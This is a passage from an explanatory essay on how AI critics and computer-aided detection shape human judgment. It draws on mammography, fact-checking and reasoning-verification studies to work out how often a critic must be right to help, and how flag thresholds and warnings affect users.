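The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The CAD group also recalled fewer patients in every row, so these readers may have been more reluctant to recall patients in general. That wouldn't easily explain why the gap was largest for cancers without a mark.

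Only ten of the 20 CAD readers completed a questionnaire afterwards. Five of them said the marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting, when in fact there were fewer correct marks on cancers.

### Why a missing mark changes people's judgment

Laziness is the obvious explanation, but Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that it is too simple. They found these effects even among readers who said they distrusted the software, and suggest three ways in which a missing mark can lead to a missed cancer:

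- The reader ends the search early, sometimes because checking false marks has used up time and attention.
- The reader notices something suspicious but dismisses it because the software didn't mark it.
- The reader wants stronger evidence before acting without a mark.

The customer could make the same mistakes with step 3. They might never read it, or wonder why the tax applies to 240 and then drop the question because the critic didn't object. Telling people to read everything helps only with the first mistake. Readers in the 2004 study were told to examine the images before looking at CAD's marks, and they still missed more cancers.

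Newer software can have a similar effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 study in which ten readers judged 60 cases, first without help and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Among cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers recalled for further testing fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

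Eye tracking showed that readers searched these cases slightly less with AI. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes seem too small to explain the whole drop, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and decided they were harmless.

The AI's false alarms did less damage. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that it wrongly marked, up from 21% without help. But everyone used the AI in the second round, and readers may have been more reluctant to recall patients in general by then, which could explain part of both results.

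Expertise only partly protects against a wrong verdict. In an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

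### How often does the critic need to be right?

Suppose a correct verdict raises a user's accuracy by g points and a wrong one lowers it by l points. If the critic is right with probability p, the average change in accuracy is

pg − (1 − p)l

This is positive only when

p > l / (g + l)

Three studies provide enough figures to estimate this break-even point. In each, the display either supported a judgment or gave no feedback on it, sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly.

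| What people saw | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact-checker's reasoning and verdict | 15 points | 16 points | 52% |
| A solver's answer with key facts highlighted | 5.7 points | 17.4 points | 75% |
| A mammogram without a CAD mark | 6 points | 25 points | 81% |

The fact-checker in the first row was right 60.5% of the time, just enough for a small average gain. The last row shows the effect of CAD leaving a case unmarked. Of the 27 unmarked cases, 18 had no cancer, so leaving the case unmarked was correct 67% of the time. That is below the break-even point, and CAD lowered average accuracy on those cases by about four points.

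Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening. If, hypothetically, one in 200 unmarked mammograms showed cancer, leaving them unmarked would be correct 99.5% of the time and would raise average accuracy. But average accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall equally. With these figures, the overall effect would be harmful if a missed cancer counted as more than about 48 unnecessary recalls.

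The break-even point also depends on how good the user is. If they copy the critic on a random share d of questions and otherwise have accuracy u, a right verdict adds d(1 − u) and a wrong one takes away du, so the break-even point is

du / (d(1 − u) + du) = u

Copying a critic's verdicts helps users only if the critic is more accurate than they are, however often they copy. Consistent with this, practised raters in the fact-checking study were more accurate than the checker on difficult sentences and did worse when they saw its verdicts. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, similarly found that computer-aided detection helped less discriminating mammogram readers and hindered more discriminating ones.

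A less accurate critic can still help people who can tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct flag on the bicycle trace raises the customer's chance of paying the right price by 40 percentage points. A false flag lowers it by only 10, because the customer can reread the problem. The break-even point is 10 / 50, so the flags help if more than 20% of them are right. If the customer couldn't check the objection and a false flag lowered the chance by 30 points, the break-even point would rise to about 43%.

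### Missing premises are hard for people and models to spot

A critic adds most when it catches errors that users overlook. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and models overlook the same errors. The study used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short description. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the reasoning. The researchers left some of it intact and planted one error in the rest by removing an important premise, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

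Each of 800 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one scenario with the model's reasoning and verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Premise removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
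| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people didn't notice the missing premise. Those who missed an error of any kind trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Confident wording also made people less critical. They reported errors 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and 50.4% of the time when it used words such as "might".

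People also seemed to judge the reasoning partly by whether they liked the verdict. When the reasoning was sound, only 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the dataset's label, but 27% did if it didn't. Users who already dislike a correct answer may therefore be receptive to a critic that objects to it.

Six models given the same task were all weak at catching missing premises. They caught only 30–68% of them, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. Even with five attempts at each item, the verifier never caught 58% of the missing premises, though it caught every contradiction every time.

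A more specific question can help, up to a point:

| Instructions to the verifier | Missing premises caught | Contradictions caught | Sound reasoning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 20% |
| Look for any of three defined types of error | 79% | 98% | 20% |
| Check especially for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 50% |

Defining the error types more than doubled the share of missing premises the critic caught, without adding false alarms. When told to look especially for missing premises, the critic caught a few more, but it flagged half of the sound reasoning and missed more contradictions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 traces lack a premise and the other 800 are sound. The critic would raise 158 true flags and 160 false ones when given the error definitions, and 180 true flags and 400 false ones when told to look especially for missing premises.

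Moral scenarios are an unusually hard test because people can disagree about the verdict and may think a missing premise is too obvious to state. If the bicycle solver had left out the tax, a reader could easily confirm the omission, but would first have to think to look for it.

### Would a model from another company help?

A critic from the same model family as the solver may have learned the same mistakes. Choosing a critic from a different family is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the two models' errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had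 especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

A critic's agreement with the solver is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 10% of problems wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of problems. If the critic failed on half of the problems the solver got wrong, both would be wrong on 5%, and a user who treated agreement as proof would miss five times as many errors.

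A calculator or a search can fail in different ways from a model, so it may add more than another model's opinion if it tests the part in doubt.

### Fewer flags leave more errors in unmarked text

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the trade-off between false alarms and unmarked errors. SpanUQ uses a model's internal activity while the model writes to give an uncertainty score to each phrase that makes a factual claim. It learns these scores from how often 20 other answers by the same model contradict the claim.

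People checked 2,000 of the claims and found 18.6% wrong. The last column gives the researchers' results, and the two middle columns follow from them.

| Share of claims flagged | Flags that are right | Wrong claims flagged | Unmarked claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 55% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 35% | 75% | 7.9% |
| 60% | 27% | 86% | 6.3% |

If the critic flagged a fifth of the claims, it would miss nearly half of the errors. If it flagged three-fifths, it would catch most of the errors, but almost three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms, and the reader would have to check most of the answer.

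The researchers warn that readers may assume someone has checked any text that isn't highlighted. The danger is greatest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim in all its answers, because SpanUQ then gives the claim a low uncertainty score. They didn't test the display with readers, but the mammography results suggest the warning is justified.

The right threshold depends on how easily users can check a flag. The July 2026 mammogram study recommends that AI developers concentrate on reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false marks. It cautions against adding more marks to do this, because readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Dixon and colleagues, whose student participants had a hard gauge to read and another task to do, concluded that false alarms were worse than misses.

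The same choice applies to AI code reviewers such as CriticGPT. Developers in open-source projects reject most code suggestions from AI agents. If many of the rejected suggestions were trivial or false alarms, developers could start to skim all suggestions and miss the serious ones.

### Do abstentions and warnings work?

If a checker abstains when it isn't sure, users may not treat "unsure" as neutral. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed people political news headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

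That model is old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes, but people could still misread an abstention. For step 3, "I couldn't tell which price the tax applies to" would be more useful than "unsure" because it gives the customer a specific question to answer.

General warnings that a checker makes mistakes may need to be forceful to work. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about CAD's drawbacks before they searched mammograms had no effect in the first experiment. A stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced over-reliance in the second, and a third experiment with fewer cancers had a similar result. The experiments were short, so they don't show whether a warning would still work after a user had seen it every day for months.

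A more specific notice beside the trace might read, "Arithmetic checked. Choice of taxable price not checked." Unlike a general warning about AI mistakes, this directs the customer to the line in the problem that shows which price is taxable. No one has yet tested such a notice with people reading a reasoning trace.
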